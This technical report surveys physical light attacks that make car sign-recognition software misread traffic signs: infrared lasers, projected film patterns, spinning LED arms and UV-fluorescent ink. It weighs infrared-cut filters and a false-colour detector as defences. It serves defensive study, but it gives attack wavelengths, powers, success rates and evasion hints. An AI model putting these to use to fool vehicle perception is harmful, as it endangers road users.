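# Software detection of adversarial light on traffic signs, and how it complements infrared filters

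## How light can make a camera misread a traffic sign

An adversarial light attack uses light alone to try to make a car's sign-recognition software misread a traffic sign. The attacker shines a pattern onto the sign or mounts a light source in front of it. The car's camera records the light together with the sign, and the software can then mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign or fail to detect a sign at all. Stickers and paint can have the same effect, but they stay on the sign for anyone to find, while an attacker can switch the light off.

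Near-infrared light, with wavelengths just beyond red at about 780 to 1000 nanometres (nm), makes the problem harder because people cannot see it but ordinary camera sensors can record it. Most colour cameras therefore have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor, which blocks near-infrared light and passes visible light. Some car cameras leave this filter out because the extra light helps them at night, and the filter cannot stop an attack that uses visible light. One possible defence in both cases is software that examines the camera image and raises an alarm when the light on a sign looks wrong. Each detector that researchers have proposed relies on a particular physical trace that the attacker's light leaves in the image.

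### How infrared light turns into false colour

A camera sensor is a grid of photosites, tiny light meters that count incoming photons but cannot distinguish their wavelengths. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the grid lets the camera record colour. The dyes in those filters work only in visible light, but silicon responds to wavelengths up to about 1100 nm. Comparing modified cameras in *Monochrome Camera Conversion*, Crowther (2022) notes that the dyes become increasingly transparent above roughly 800 nm. Near-infrared photons therefore pass through all three kinds of filter, and the photosites count them as if they were red, green or blue. This produces false colour, which Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) describe in *Invisible Reflections* as usually purple or magenta and sometimes orange.

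Park and Kang (2016), in *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*, worked out what the extra light does to a colour. Between 700 and 800 nm the three channels still respond differently from one another, so the infrared has a tint of its own. Between 800 and 1100 nm the three responses are practically identical, and the light adds the same amount, δ, to each channel:

$$R = R_0 + \delta, \quad G = G_0 + \delta, \quad B = B_0 + \delta$$

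Here $R_0$, $G_0$ and $B_0$ are the values that light below 800 nm would give by itself. Adding the same amount $\delta$ to each channel does not change the hue, which depends only on the differences between channels. But it multiplies the saturation, the distance of a colour from grey, by $I_0/(I_0+\delta)$, where $I_0$ is the mean of the three original values. For example, a sign red of (180, 30, 30) has a mean of 80 and a saturation of 0.63 by Park and Kang's measure. Adding 60 to each channel turns it into a pink of (240, 90, 90), with the same hue but a saturation of 0.36.

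An LED that emits at 860 nm can look magenta to a camera without an infrared filter, although by the reasoning above it should look white or grey. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, where they used such LEDs for their attack, and they attribute it to the spectral sensitivity of the sensor. White balance, in which the camera multiplies the channels by different factors so that a white object looks white under the prevailing light, probably contributes too. A note on the citizen-science site Public Lab attributes the magenta hue of home-made near-infrared photographs to it. For example, if a camera doubles red, multiplies blue by 1.8 and leaves green unchanged, an infrared contribution of 60 in every channel becomes 120 in red, 60 in green and 108 in blue, which is magenta. These figures are invented, but boosting red and blue is common practice.

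The tint thus depends on the camera as much as on the light. When Sato and colleagues photographed their laser spot on a sign with four infrared-sensitive cameras, its colour differed visibly between them. On one automotive camera with an OnSemi sensor, the laser raised blue values by at least 30 levels more than red or green, on a scale of 0 to 255, at all but the lowest laser powers. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) lit signs with an infrared lamp and found that red rose most. A colour rule tuned to the laser on the OnSemi camera could easily miss the lamp light in their set-up.

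False colour does not prove an attack, because sunlight also contains infrared. UNC Computer Science's *Purpose of IR Filter in Color Cameras* warns of "strange colors" when a colour camera works in daylight without an infrared filter. Most dyes and pigments are partly transparent to near-infrared light, so a surface's brightness in that band depends more on its material than on its colour. Park and Kang photographed black paper and black velvet paper that matched in visible light. Without the filter, standard colour correction could not restore the black of materials that reflect infrared strongly, such as fabric.

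Automatic exposure affects how strong a trace infrared light leaves in the image. A camera gathers light for longer in the dark than in bright surroundings, so the same infrared source stands out at night and fades by day. Sato and colleagues measured this indoors between 50 and 300 lux, the unit of illumination on a surface (an ordinary lit room has a few hundred). They found that the brightness their laser added fell with the logarithm of the room light. A light source can also change the exposure. When Kühr and colleagues used a larger source, the camera shortened its exposure and the rest of the frame went darker.

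Where the light is too strong for the exposure, pixels saturate. All three channels reach or come close to 255, the maximum in an 8-bit image, so the pixels look white instead of tinted. The tint remains visible only around the edge of the bright region, where the light is weaker.

### How the software reads a sign, and where a detector fits in

Sign recognition software uses one of two designs. A single-stage system runs one neural network over the whole frame to draw a box around each sign and identify its type. This is fast but performs poorly when there are many sign types. Sato and colleagues cite work on a worldwide sign collection in which single-stage recognition did not perform acceptably on 314 types. A two-stage system uses one network to find signs of any type and crop them out of the frame, and a second network, the classifier, to identify each sign's type.

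The same light can cause different errors in the two designs. In tests by Sato and colleagues, a successful attack on a single-stage system usually stopped it from detecting the sign. In a two-stage system, the classifier mislabeled the cropped image of the sign. The team cropped these images by hand, however, so the tests give little evidence about whether the first network would have found the sign.

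A detector for attack light can work on the whole camera frame or on a crop of the sign. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide a car's vision system into stages that begin with sensing, data processing, and then perception and inference. Kühr and colleagues apply their detector to the whole captured image before inference starts. Sato and colleagues apply theirs to the crop, after the software has found the sign and before the classifier labels it. Zimmer and colleagues also examine images of signs.

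Cropping keeps most of what surrounds a sign on a street, such as lamps, tail lights and shop windows, out of the analysis. But if the attacker's light hides the sign from the first network, there is no crop, and a detector that needs one never runs. Sato and colleagues took the crops for their detector from the output of a sign-detection model, so their method assumes that the model still finds the sign.

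### Three infrared attacks and the traces they leave

Researchers designed each of the main detectors to counter one of three attacks. An attack trace, a term from Sato and colleagues, is the set of pixels that the attacker's light has changed.

The team's own laser-reflection attack puts one round spot of infrared laser light on the sign. Its two best-known figures come from different tests. In the first, nothing moved, and a laser 25 m from a speed-limit sign needed only 26 milliwatts to make a classifier misread the sign every time. Beyond 25 m, the success rate dropped to zero. In the second, a car carrying the camera started 12 m from the sign and drove towards it at 5, 8 or 13 km/h. The software misread at least 80.5% of the frames, but the laser was only 1.5 to 3 m from the sign and ran at higher power. The team did not report results for a distant, weak laser and a moving car together.

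In frames from the moving car, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the speed-limit sign, while the stop sign had the lowest success rates. Sato and colleagues attribute this to contrast, because the spot shows up better on white than on red. The spot's position also mattered. When placed at random on the stop sign, it fooled the tested systems in 0 to 20% of cases. The daytime tests took place at about 980 lux, no brighter than an overcast day, and the team expects the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the attacker uses a considerably more dangerous class of laser.

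The laser leaves a single tinted disc in the image, which covered 7 to 17% of the sign in the outdoor tests. The disc has a fine grain of bright and dark dots because the waves of a laser beam are in step. When they scatter off the slightly rough metal of a sign, they reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. Ordinary lamps and LEDs do not produce a strong grain like this.

The film-projection attack of Zimmer and colleagues replaces the laser with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film. The equipment costs under 50 US dollars. The lamp lights the whole sign and the print blocks the light in places, so in the camera image the sign looks tinted except for many small, scattered squares that keep their normal colour. The image has no laser grain, but it has many edges that do not belong on a traffic sign.

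A pattern of squares gives the attacker far more to vary than a single disc does. This allows targeted attacks, which make the software give one particular wrong answer. Sato and colleagues aimed only for any wrong answer. Zimmer and colleagues made the software read a 100 km/h limit as 30 km/h, for example, and stop signs as speed limits. Their outdoor success rates were as follows.

| Intended error | Camera parked | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
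|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not found at all | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Each percentage in the parked column is based on ten printed patterns, so 80% means eight of the ten. The other two columns count video frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the first two rows, the attack seems to work better from a moving car, probably because of this difference in counting. The sign in the test parking lot received about 1000 lux, much like in the daytime laser runs. The last row is a problem for any detector that needs a cropped image.

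Kühr and colleagues' rotating-LED attack puts a spinning arm of infrared LEDs in front of the sign instead of lighting the sign itself. The camera blends the moving lights into a shape, either a full disc or two opposite wedges. The arm is nearly transparent to people while it spins, and the attacker can switch the LEDs on by remote control for a chosen car. The blending works only if the exposure lasts for about a full turn of the arm, which restricts the attack to dusk, night and other dim conditions.

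The team tested the attack on 12 recognition models at distances of 5 to 20 m, and its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. One model, a ResNet-50 trained on German signs, misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. Another, a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, resisted the stop-sign attack in seven of eight combinations of shape and distance and failed completely in the eighth. Many models recovered at 5 m, so a car might still read the stop sign correctly, but late. In a driving test at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, seven models misread 23 to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. The two models that the team studied most closely read both full-size test signs correctly in every frame when the arm was turning with the LEDs off, so the light caused the errors, not the hardware in front of the sign.

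The LEDs leave the brightest of the three traces because their light reaches the camera directly instead of reflecting off the sign. The trace is a glowing disc or pair of wedges, saturated to white in the middle, with a magenta fringe. Its glare spreads further at night when the exposure is long.

None of the three teams tested the software of a production car, so it is unclear how a commercial system would respond. They used publicly known model designs, mostly trained on public collections of sign images, and sensors identical or similar to those used in cars.

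### Attacks with visible light

Visible light can cause similar misreadings, and an infrared filter does not block it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use projectors, laser beams, flickering light and shadows. In one of them, SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), a projector casts a computed pattern onto the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe a round mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then read as 80. They also describe GhostStripe, in which LEDs flicker without people noticing. Most camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which reads out the image row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. Kühr and colleagues also built a version of their spinning arm with visible LEDs. Blue, cyan and magenta discs made the software misread a stop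 sign in every frame at all four distances, while red, green and yellow ones were much less reliable. Most of these attacks are less secret than infrared ones, since a driver or passer-by may notice the light. In one respect they are harder for software to detect. Magenta light from a projector really is magenta, so the software cannot look for a false colour and has to rely on shape, flicker or a mismatch with the rest of the scene.

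### Counting successes and alarms

Three rates recur in this research. The attack success rate is the share of attacked frames or trials in which the software misreads or misses the sign. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unattacked, or benign, images that it flags. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.

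Suppose a camera records 100 frames of a stop sign under attack and the classifier misreads 80 of them, for an attack success rate of 80%. A detector flags 90 of the same 100 frames, so its true positive rate is 90%. It also flags 20 of 1,000 frames of ordinary signs, for a false positive rate of 2% and a true negative rate of 98%. The car's owner would most like to know how many frames were both misread and unflagged, but these rates aren't enough to work that out. The ten frames the detector missed could all be among the 80 misread ones, or all among the 20 that the classifier got right. Faint traces could plausibly go undetected without affecting the classifier, in which case the detector is better than its true positive rate suggests. An attacker would look for a trace just strong enough to fool the classifier but too weak for the detector to flag.

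## What an infrared filter stops and what it leaves to software

An infrared-cut filter is a thin plate of coated or tinted glass that prevents false colour by reflecting or absorbing most near-infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Its transmission curve gives the percentage of light that passes at each wavelength, and its cutoff is the wavelength at which that percentage falls to half. A typical camera filter passes about 90% of the light from violet to orange, reaches its cutoff at roughly 650 nm, and passes at most a few per cent between about 700 and 1000 nm. Filters differ, especially in how far into the infrared they block light.

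All three infrared attacks used wavelengths well above such a cutoff. Sato and colleagues used a 780 nm laser for most tests and 830 and 980 nm for others. Zimmer and colleagues used a 12-watt lamp at 808 nm, after early trials with a weaker one at 850 nm. Kühr and colleagues chose 860 nm LEDs because colour sensors have a local peak in sensitivity between about 800 and 900 nm.

A filter with a cutoff of 650 nm leaves an attacker no wavelength that is short enough to pass the filter but too long for people to see, because people still see deep red at 650 nm. Some can even see slightly into the infrared. In the 2021 attack paper *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 100 men and 100 women. Seven of them could see light beyond 780 nm, and none could see light beyond 900 nm.

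Leakage at steep angles is a risk mainly at the far end of the blocked band. A reflective coating is a stack of thin layers, and light that crosses them at a slant shifts the whole transmission curve towards shorter wavelengths:

$$\lambda(\theta) = \lambda_0\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{n}\right)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the position of an edge of the curve for light that arrives head-on, $\theta$ is the angle of arrival, and $n$ is the effective refractive index of the coating. With $n = 1.8$ and an angle of 30 degrees, a cutoff of 650 nm moves to 624 nm. The camera loses some red but gains no infrared near the cutoff. But if the filter blocks light only up to 1000 nm, that limit moves to 961 nm, and a 980 nm laser gets through. Tinted glass does not have this problem, but its curve falls more gradually, so many cameras combine it with a coating.

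The far end matters because lasers work there too. At 980 nm, Sato and colleagues needed 17 milliwatts to make a classifier misread the stop sign every time, against 37 at 830 nm. (Their paper comments that shorter wavelengths need less power, which these two figures contradict.)

Even a leaky filter makes an attack much harder. If 1% of the light passes, the attacker needs a hundred times the power to leave the same trace. The attack that worked from 25 m with a 26-milliwatt laser would need 2.6 watts, over five times the threshold for the most dangerous class of lasers.

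### A direct test of the filter

Kühr and colleagues tested a near-infrared filter against their rotating-LED attack. They photographed the spinning arm with and without the filter, using the same type of sensor, a Sony IMX708. Two classifiers misread every unfiltered image but read every filtered one correctly, at an average confidence of about 93%, and the arm's light was no longer visible in the filtered images. The result was the same for the two wedges and the full disc. The filtered images looked darker, which the team attributes to the missing infrared reflections.

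Only the filter changed, so it almost certainly caused the difference. It did not seem to make the sign harder to read. In a separate test without a filter, with the arm turning and its LEDs off, the same two classifiers recognised a stop sign with average confidences of 98% and 71%. But the paper's account of the filter test omits the cutoff wavelength, distance and number of images, and covers only one light source.

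None of the three teams published a matching comparison for the laser or the printed film. Zimmer and colleagues state that a filter would hide their pattern completely. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues used a normal camera with a filter to stand in for the human eye, which cannot see the laser. Both wavelengths fall in the band that filters are made to block, so there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

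### Why software might still be needed

If a piece of glass works this well, a software detector needs a justification. The usual argument has four premises:

- Some car cameras have no filter.
- Fitting one costs night vision, or comes too late for cars already on the road.
- Some attacks use visible light, which every filter has to pass.
- Software can recognise the attacks that get through.

On a camera without an infrared filter, detection software is a substitute for one. It complements a filter only if it catches attacks that the filter lets through, which means attacks using visible light. But the two detectors that look for false colour, the colour-histogram detector and the speckle detector, are aimed at infrared light, so a good filter would leave them almost nothing to find. Whether software can recognise attacks at all depends on detection rates, false alarms and what an attacker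 can do to avoid detection, all of which differ between detectors.

### Which car cameras lack a filter

Manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have an infrared filter, as Sato and colleagues point out. The claim that researchers repeat most often is that the Tesla Model 3 has none. Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both cite a 2021 paper for this, in which Wang and colleagues used infrared light to make a Model 3 register a red traffic light that people could not see. The experiment shows that the car's camera responded to infrared light, but it does not prove that the camera had no filter. By Sato and colleagues' account, the attack needed a 30-watt lamp pointing straight at the camera from 12 m away, and a poor filter might let some of such a strong light through.

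In their slides, Sato and colleagues say they confirmed that one mass-produced car, which they do not name, had no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues list sensing systems by Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to near-infrared light, and a recent camera module from e-con Systems as having no filter. However, one of the automotive cameras that Sato and colleagues attacked, with an OmniVision sensor, did have a filter, and they had to use it with the filter removed.

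Newer Teslas may also have an infrared filter. A table in Electrek's late-2025 article *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* lists a "standard" lens coating for the older Hardware 3 cameras and an infrared-cut coating for Hardware 4, which arrived about two years before the article. A Model 3 that researchers tested by 2021 must therefore have had the older cameras. The table is weak evidence, however, because it gives no source and names a different sensor for Hardware 4 than the article's text does.

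The table describes the older sensor as having one red photosite for every three clear ones, with no green or blue. Tests of the infrared detectors used cameras that record all three colours. If the table is right, a software rule that looks for too much red and blue could not run on the older Teslas without changes.

Other researchers doubt that the problem is widespread. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) say that most commercial cameras have an infrared-cut filter, which makes infrared attacks easy to counter. They cite market reports and filter manufacturers' pages, which cover cameras in general and contain little about cars. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) describes near-infrared cameras as the usual choice for monitoring the driver inside the cabin, but still a research subject for use outside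 the car. It is describing cameras with their own infrared lamps, so this does not rule out that cars use ordinary colour cameras without a filter.

Some cars on the road can therefore probably detect infrared light, but none of these sources gives the proportion. If Tesla did change its coating, that proportion may be falling.

### What a filter costs

Zimmer and colleagues give two reasons against fitting infrared filters. The first is that a filter makes the camera worse at night, when infrared light helps it find lane markings and other details. The second is cost, since Tesla alone sold over 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. Wang and colleagues made the same cost argument in 2021, citing 500,000 autonomous vehicles a year. Neither paper gives a price per filter, and filters are standard in consumer cameras, so they are unlikely to be expensive.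 The cost argument is much stronger for cars already sold, because a workshop would have to open or replace each camera. Kühr and colleagues also consider such a change potentially infeasible.

The loss of night vision is a more serious objection, but none of the attack papers measures it. The loss depends on how much infrared light is present. Halogen headlamps emit a lot of it and white LED headlamps emit hardly any, so a car with LED headlamps should lose less by having a filter. Traffic signs also need the extra light less than most objects do, because their surface sends headlamp light back towards the car. But if the same camera has to detect both signs and pedestrians, a filter could make unlit pedestrians harder to see.

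A software update avoids both costs, but it needs computing power. Electrek reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted in January 2025 that the Hardware 3 computer would not support unsupervised driving. The older cars, which are the most likely to lack a filter, may therefore have the least computing power to spare for a detector.

Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting the filter on the sign instead of the camera. They covered a 20 km/h sign with infrared-absorbing films, but in natural light the films made the sign considerably harder to recognise.

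### Glowing ink and other visible light

The attack by Yuan and colleagues also gets past an infrared-cut filter. The attacker paints a sign with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow, so the attack is harder to spot in advance than one that uses a projector or a spinning arm with coloured LEDs.

Fluorescence turns invisible light into visible light. A molecule in the ink absorbs an ultraviolet photon, loses part of the energy within a few nanoseconds and emits the rest as a new photon. The new photon has less energy and therefore a longer wavelength, which is in the visible range if the ink is suitable. The red and blue inks responded best to ultraviolet light at 348 and 360 nm, and the green ink responded best at 430 nm, which is visible violet light. An ultraviolet filter on the camera would not help, because the ultraviolet light only has to reach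 the sign.

Before painting anything, Yuan and colleagues simulate the ink as one or more coloured circles on a photograph of the sign. Each pixel inside a circle becomes a mixture of the sign's colour $x$ and the ink's colour $\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the opacity of the glow:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma$$

A search program then varies the position, size, colour and opacity of the circles to look for a combination that misleads the recognition software with as little ink as possible. It tests each candidate under changes of angle, distance and brightness. It needs access only to the software's output, not its internal workings.

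For the road tests, the team placed a painted sign 1.5 m above the ground with an ultraviolet lamp 2 m away. They recorded video with a Tesla Model Y and then ran it through their own recognition models on a computer, so the results do not show how Tesla's software would respond. They tried to make a model detect a stop sign on a blank board, fail to detect a real sign, or misclassify one. The table gives the range of success rates across the models.

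| Attacker's goal | 200 lux | 1000 lux | 3000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees a sign that is not there | 98–99% | 88–95% | 83–90% |
| Model misses a real sign | 88–92% | 65–69% | 26–31% |
| Model misreads a real sign | 99–100% | 92–94% | 75–84% |

The attack weakens in brighter light but still works at three times the brightness of the daytime laser and film tests. It also worked during slow driving, with four classifiers misreading between 83 and 97% of the frames at 15 km/h.

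Yuan and colleagues call the attack invisible, which describes the ink before the ultraviolet lamp comes on. Under the lamp, the ink glows with visible light, and a driver who looks at the sign could see it. Some ultraviolet lamps also look purple, and the ink became slightly visible over the five days the team observed it. The attacker has to touch the sign, and has to keep the lamp close to it because air scatters and absorbs ultraviolet light. None of these practical obstacles depends on the car's camera.

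As a defence, Yuan and colleagues propose detailed digital maps that record which sign stands where. Zimmer and colleagues object that such maps are often missing or out of date, for example on new roads and at construction sites. They also argue that even with a correct map, a car that sees a 20 km/h sign where the map shows 80 will probably brake.

Glowing ink therefore supports adding some further check to a car with a filter, though not the infrared detectors in particular. The ink has no laser grain, its colour is real, and the simulated patterns are a few circles, which may add too few shapes to a sign for the shape-count detector to notice.

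### Options between a filter and no filter

A camera can block infrared light only some of the time, or only at some pixels. Many security cameras have a filter that a small motor moves in front of the sensor by day and out of the way at night. On a car, this would protect against the laser and film attacks in daylight but would give no protection in the dark, when infrared light stands out most and the rotating-LED attack works. Zimmer and colleagues mention a newer sensor design that keeps colours accurate by day without a moving filter, but it remains sensitive to infrared light at night, which would leave the same weakness.

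A filter could instead pass visible light and one narrow infrared band, matched to the car's own infrared lamp. If that band were around 940 nm, the filter would block the sources that the three teams used in their main tests. An attacker could then buy LEDs for that band, and Wang and colleagues found that two Sony sensors picked up a 940 nm LED.

RGB-IR sensors measure infrared light instead of blocking it. In addition to red, green and blue pixels, they have a fourth type behind a filter that passes only near-infrared light. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, camera modules inside cars already use these sensors frequently. Park and Kang studied colour restoration for a sensor of this kind. If the infrared light adds the same amount to each channel, software can subtract the infrared reading to recover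 the sign's true colour.

Subtraction fails where the light is too strong. Suppose a sign has a red value of 180 and the attacker's light adds 100. The sum is 280, but the camera records its maximum of 255, so subtracting 100 gives 155 instead of 180. In a fully saturated area, such as the middle of the rotating-LED trace, the sign's colour is lost. The infrared pixels could still reveal that something is wrong, because they would show a bright disc or a pattern of squares where a normal sign looks fairly even. Sunlight and another car's infrared lamps also light up signs, so a detector would have to judge the pattern as well as the brightness.

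A car could also compare a filtered view with an unfiltered one. After software matches the two images in brightness and position, subtracting one from the other leaves mainly infrared light. The paired photographs by Kühr and colleagues illustrate the principle, since the arm's light appears in only one of them, but the team used them to test the filter and did not build a detector. Two cameras side by side view a nearby sign from slightly different angles, which makes the images hard to align. One camera with a moving filter avoids this, but the car moves between exposures. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 m if the switch takes a tenth of a second.

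A car with two cameras can more simply read signs with the filtered one and use the unfiltered one to look for people and lane markings in the dark. Electrek's table lists two or three front cameras per Tesla, so this would not necessarily require an extra camera. The comparison would then be needed only to report an attack, since the infrared light could no longer change how the car reads the sign.

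The fixed filter is the only one of these arrangements that the three attack teams tested against an attack on signs. Switchable filters and infrared pixels are established technology, but using them against such attacks is still a proposal, as is comparing two views.

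## Detecting false colour around overexposed regions

On a camera without an infrared filter, software has to find the attacker's light in the image. Kühr and colleagues' colour-histogram detector searches the whole image for overexposed regions and checks whether the surrounding pixels are magenta. It uses no neural network and needs no information about the sign. The team, who call the detector a proof of concept, designed it for their own rotating-LED attack, which produces a disc or wedges bright enough to saturate the sensor.

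### The steps

1. Mark every pixel whose red, green and blue values are all at least 255 − δ, where δ is a tolerance.
2. Group marked pixels that touch, even diagonally, into regions. The program starts from one marked pixel, adds its marked neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds no more.
3. Drop every region below a minimum size, which is either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed share of the image, whichever is larger.
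4. Draw a rectangle around each remaining region and enlarge it by a margin that depends on a setting γ.
5. Find the highest value in the rectangle, which is usually 255. For each channel, count the pixels in the top five levels, usually 251 to 255.
6. Flag the region if the red count and the blue count both exceed the green count.

The algorithm outputs a yes or no for each region. Presumably a single yes is enough to raise an alarm, but the paper does not state this. It also gives no values for δ, γ or the minimum size, so another team could not repeat the test exactly. The printed algorithm multiplies the region's width and height by γ twice, possibly by mistake. With γ = 0.5, the rectangle therefore grows by a quarter of the region's width on each side instead of by half.

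### Why the halo matters and the core does not

The middle of the LED disc is white in the image, so its colour reveals nothing. If δ is no more than 4, every pixel in this saturated core falls in the top five levels of all three channels. The core then adds the same number to each count and has no effect on the comparison. If "high" means in the top five levels, the difference between the red count $r_R$ and the green count $r_G$ is

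$$r_R - r_G = N(\text{red high, green not}) - N(\text{green high, red not})$$

where $N$ is the number of such pixels in the rectangle. The same holds for blue and green. Only pixels with some high channels and some lower ones matter, and most of these lie in the halo, where the light is fading.

In the earlier white-balance example, red is doubled, blue is multiplied by 1.8 and green is unchanged. If infrared light adds the same raw value to every channel, red becomes high at a raw value of 126, blue at 140 and green at 251. Pixels with raw values from 140 to 250 are therefore high in red and blue but not in green. Because the light fades outwards from the disc, these pixels form a magenta halo around the core.

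A white lamp has no such ring, because white balance makes its three channels equal. Real lamps are seldom perfectly white, but their tints usually range from yellowish to bluish. A yellowish lamp is strongest in red and weakest in blue, and a bluish one is the reverse. Green is in the middle in both cases, so one of the two conditions fails.

The following counts are invented to show the calculation.

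| Pixels in the rectangle | Infrared disc | Yellowish white lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated core | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| High red outside the core | 900 | 420 |
| High green outside the core | 60 | 380 |
| High blue outside the core | 700 | 290 |
| Red count | 5,900 | 5,420 |
| Green count | 5,060 | 5,380 |
| Blue count | 5,700 | 5,290 |
| Flagged? | Yes | No, blue is below green |

The lamp avoids an alarm by only 90 pixels out of more than 5,000. The rule has no minimum difference, so a single pixel can change the result. If a lamp were so neutral that only random noise separated the three counts, green would come last, causing a false alarm, about one time in three. Requiring red and blue to exceed green by 5% would prevent most of these false alarms and still catch the disc in the example, but it would miss fainter halos.

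The width of the halo depends on how gradually the light fades. Glare widens it, and the lens may too. OEM Cameras' *IR Corrected vs Standard Lenses* explains that standard lenses focus infrared and visible light in different planes, which makes infrared light look softer. A wider halo should help the detector.

### What the detector caught

Kühr and colleagues ran the detector on more than 180,000 images from their attack tests, of which about 27,000 were benign. The table gives the diameter of the disc that the spinning arm sweeps out.

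| Test | Diameter | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 30 cm | 79.25% | 99.97% |
| 30 km/h sign | 30 cm | 78.39% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign | 20 cm | 55.45% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, portable arm | 15 cm | 98.30% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign | 10 cm | 66.26% | 100% |
| Stop sign at night | 30 cm | 98.89% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign at night | 30 cm | 89.08% | 100% |
| Stop sign, arm in a different place | 30 cm | 68.51% | no benign images |

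The team writes that the true positive rate decreases for smaller displays, but in the table the rate is highest at 15 cm and lowest at 20 cm. Something other than size must therefore explain many of the misses. The portable arm had a different motor and mounting, and the team also used it in their driving test. Automatic exposure may also have contributed, because it made the smaller discs differ in brightness in the images. The paper does not break the rates down by distance. A disc covers a sixteenth as many pixels from 20 m as from 5 m, so the minimum size could have removed some distant discs.

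Both signs had higher detection rates at night, probably because the wider glare puts more pixels in the halo. This helps because the attack is limited to dim conditions.

In the last test, the team deliberately misplaced the arm, partly covering the S of the stop sign. The detector does not use the sign's position, so the drop from 79 to 69% probably comes from something else in the rectangle or from a different exposure. From 5 and 10 m, the misplaced disc fooled the two main classifiers in at most about 5% of frames, which means that many of the alarms in this test were for harmless light.

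More worrying, the detector missed 44.6% of the attacked images. With the 20 cm disc, one of those classifiers, ConvNeXt small, misread at least 98.3% of the frames for every combination of shape and distance. If both figures refer to the same frames, at least 42.9% of them were misread without an alarm.

### Innocent lights

Two false positives in about 27,000 images is an excellent result, though its significance depends on what the images contained. The images showed the same signs with the arm's LEDs switched off. Kühr and colleagues took the daytime images indoors and lit the signs with two LED car headlamps for the night tests. An image without a saturated region cannot cause an alarm, whatever its colours, and they do not report how many of the benign images had such a region. Both false positives came from the daytime stop-sign test, the only one with a rate below 100%. Many of the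 images were also neighbouring frames from the same videos, so they represent far fewer than 27,000 separate situations.

The lights on a busy road would be a harder test of the rule. A brake light with red LEDs should not cause an alarm, because its halo is red and blue stays below green. Older brake lights could cause one, because their filament bulbs also emit infrared light. If the red plastic cover lets the infrared through, a camera without an infrared filter adds a magenta tint to the red, and blue may then exceed green.

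Visible magenta light is almost certain to cause false alarms if it is bright enough. Wang and colleagues found that a camera records infrared light in the same colour as visible magenta light, so a purple shop sign can produce the halo that the detector is designed to find. This weakness could occasionally be useful, because the detector should also flag the magenta disc of the visible rotating-LED attack if it saturates, even on a camera with an infrared filter. The detector should miss the equally successful blue and cyan discs, since blue light lacks the red excess and cyan light contains too much green. Kühr and colleagues did not test the detector on these discs.

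The effect of a low sun is harder to predict. When the sun is behind the car, the white parts of a reflective sign can saturate. In visible light alone, the halo around them would be yellowish and would not meet the blue condition. But the infrared in sunlight also tints the image if the camera has no infrared filter. Raspberry Pi warns that daylight pictures from one of its unfiltered camera modules may have a strong cast, typically pink, and a pink halo can meet both conditions.

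Some harmless devices emit near-infrared light on purpose. *Convolutional Neural Network-based Optical Camera Communication System for Internet of Vehicles* (2019) describes near-infrared LEDs on vehicles that send data to a camera. The system's software rejects large bright regions, such as the sky, and regions that do not look like a spot, such as LED signs and advertising boards. The colour-histogram detector sets a minimum region size but no maximum and does not check shape, so it would examine all of these. For an overexposed sky, the rectangle could cover most of the image, and the comparison would then depend on bright pixels unrelated to any traffic sign.

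Judging by the paper's description, the benign images contained no brake lights, magenta lighting or sunlight on a sign. The closest case was the reflection of the LED headlamps at night, which is easy to handle because the headlamps emit hardly any infrared.

### Calibrating the rule to a camera

All the images came from one type of sensor, the Sony IMX708, on which the LEDs look magenta. Kühr and colleagues state that the colour rule is specific to the sensor and that users have to derive it from the sensor's spectral response, which is how strongly each channel reacts to each wavelength. In simplified form, the rule works if

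$$g_R s_R > g_G s_G \quad \text{and} \quad g_B s_B > g_G s_G$$

where $s$ is a channel's response at the attacker's wavelength and $g$ is the factor by which white balance multiplies that channel.

Published response curves often end at too short a wavelength to supply $s$. Raspberry Pi provides curves for two related cameras without a filter, but they stop at 800 nm, short of the 860 nm LEDs. In *Raspberry Pi Camera spectral response curves*, khufkens digitised the curves for two older models, but these stop at 700 nm, with a note that the near-infrared part still has to be measured. Knowing $s$ at one wavelength is also not enough, because the channels still differ below 800 nm. According to the camera maker RED, red filters let through slightly more light there than green and blue filters do, so a 780 nm laser and an 860 nm LED can differ in tint on the same camera.

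The white-balance factors change with the scene. Under yellowish street lamps, a camera lowers the red factor and raises the blue one. If $g_R s_R$ falls below $g_G s_G$, infrared light appears bluish in the image and the rule fails, even though the sensor has not changed.

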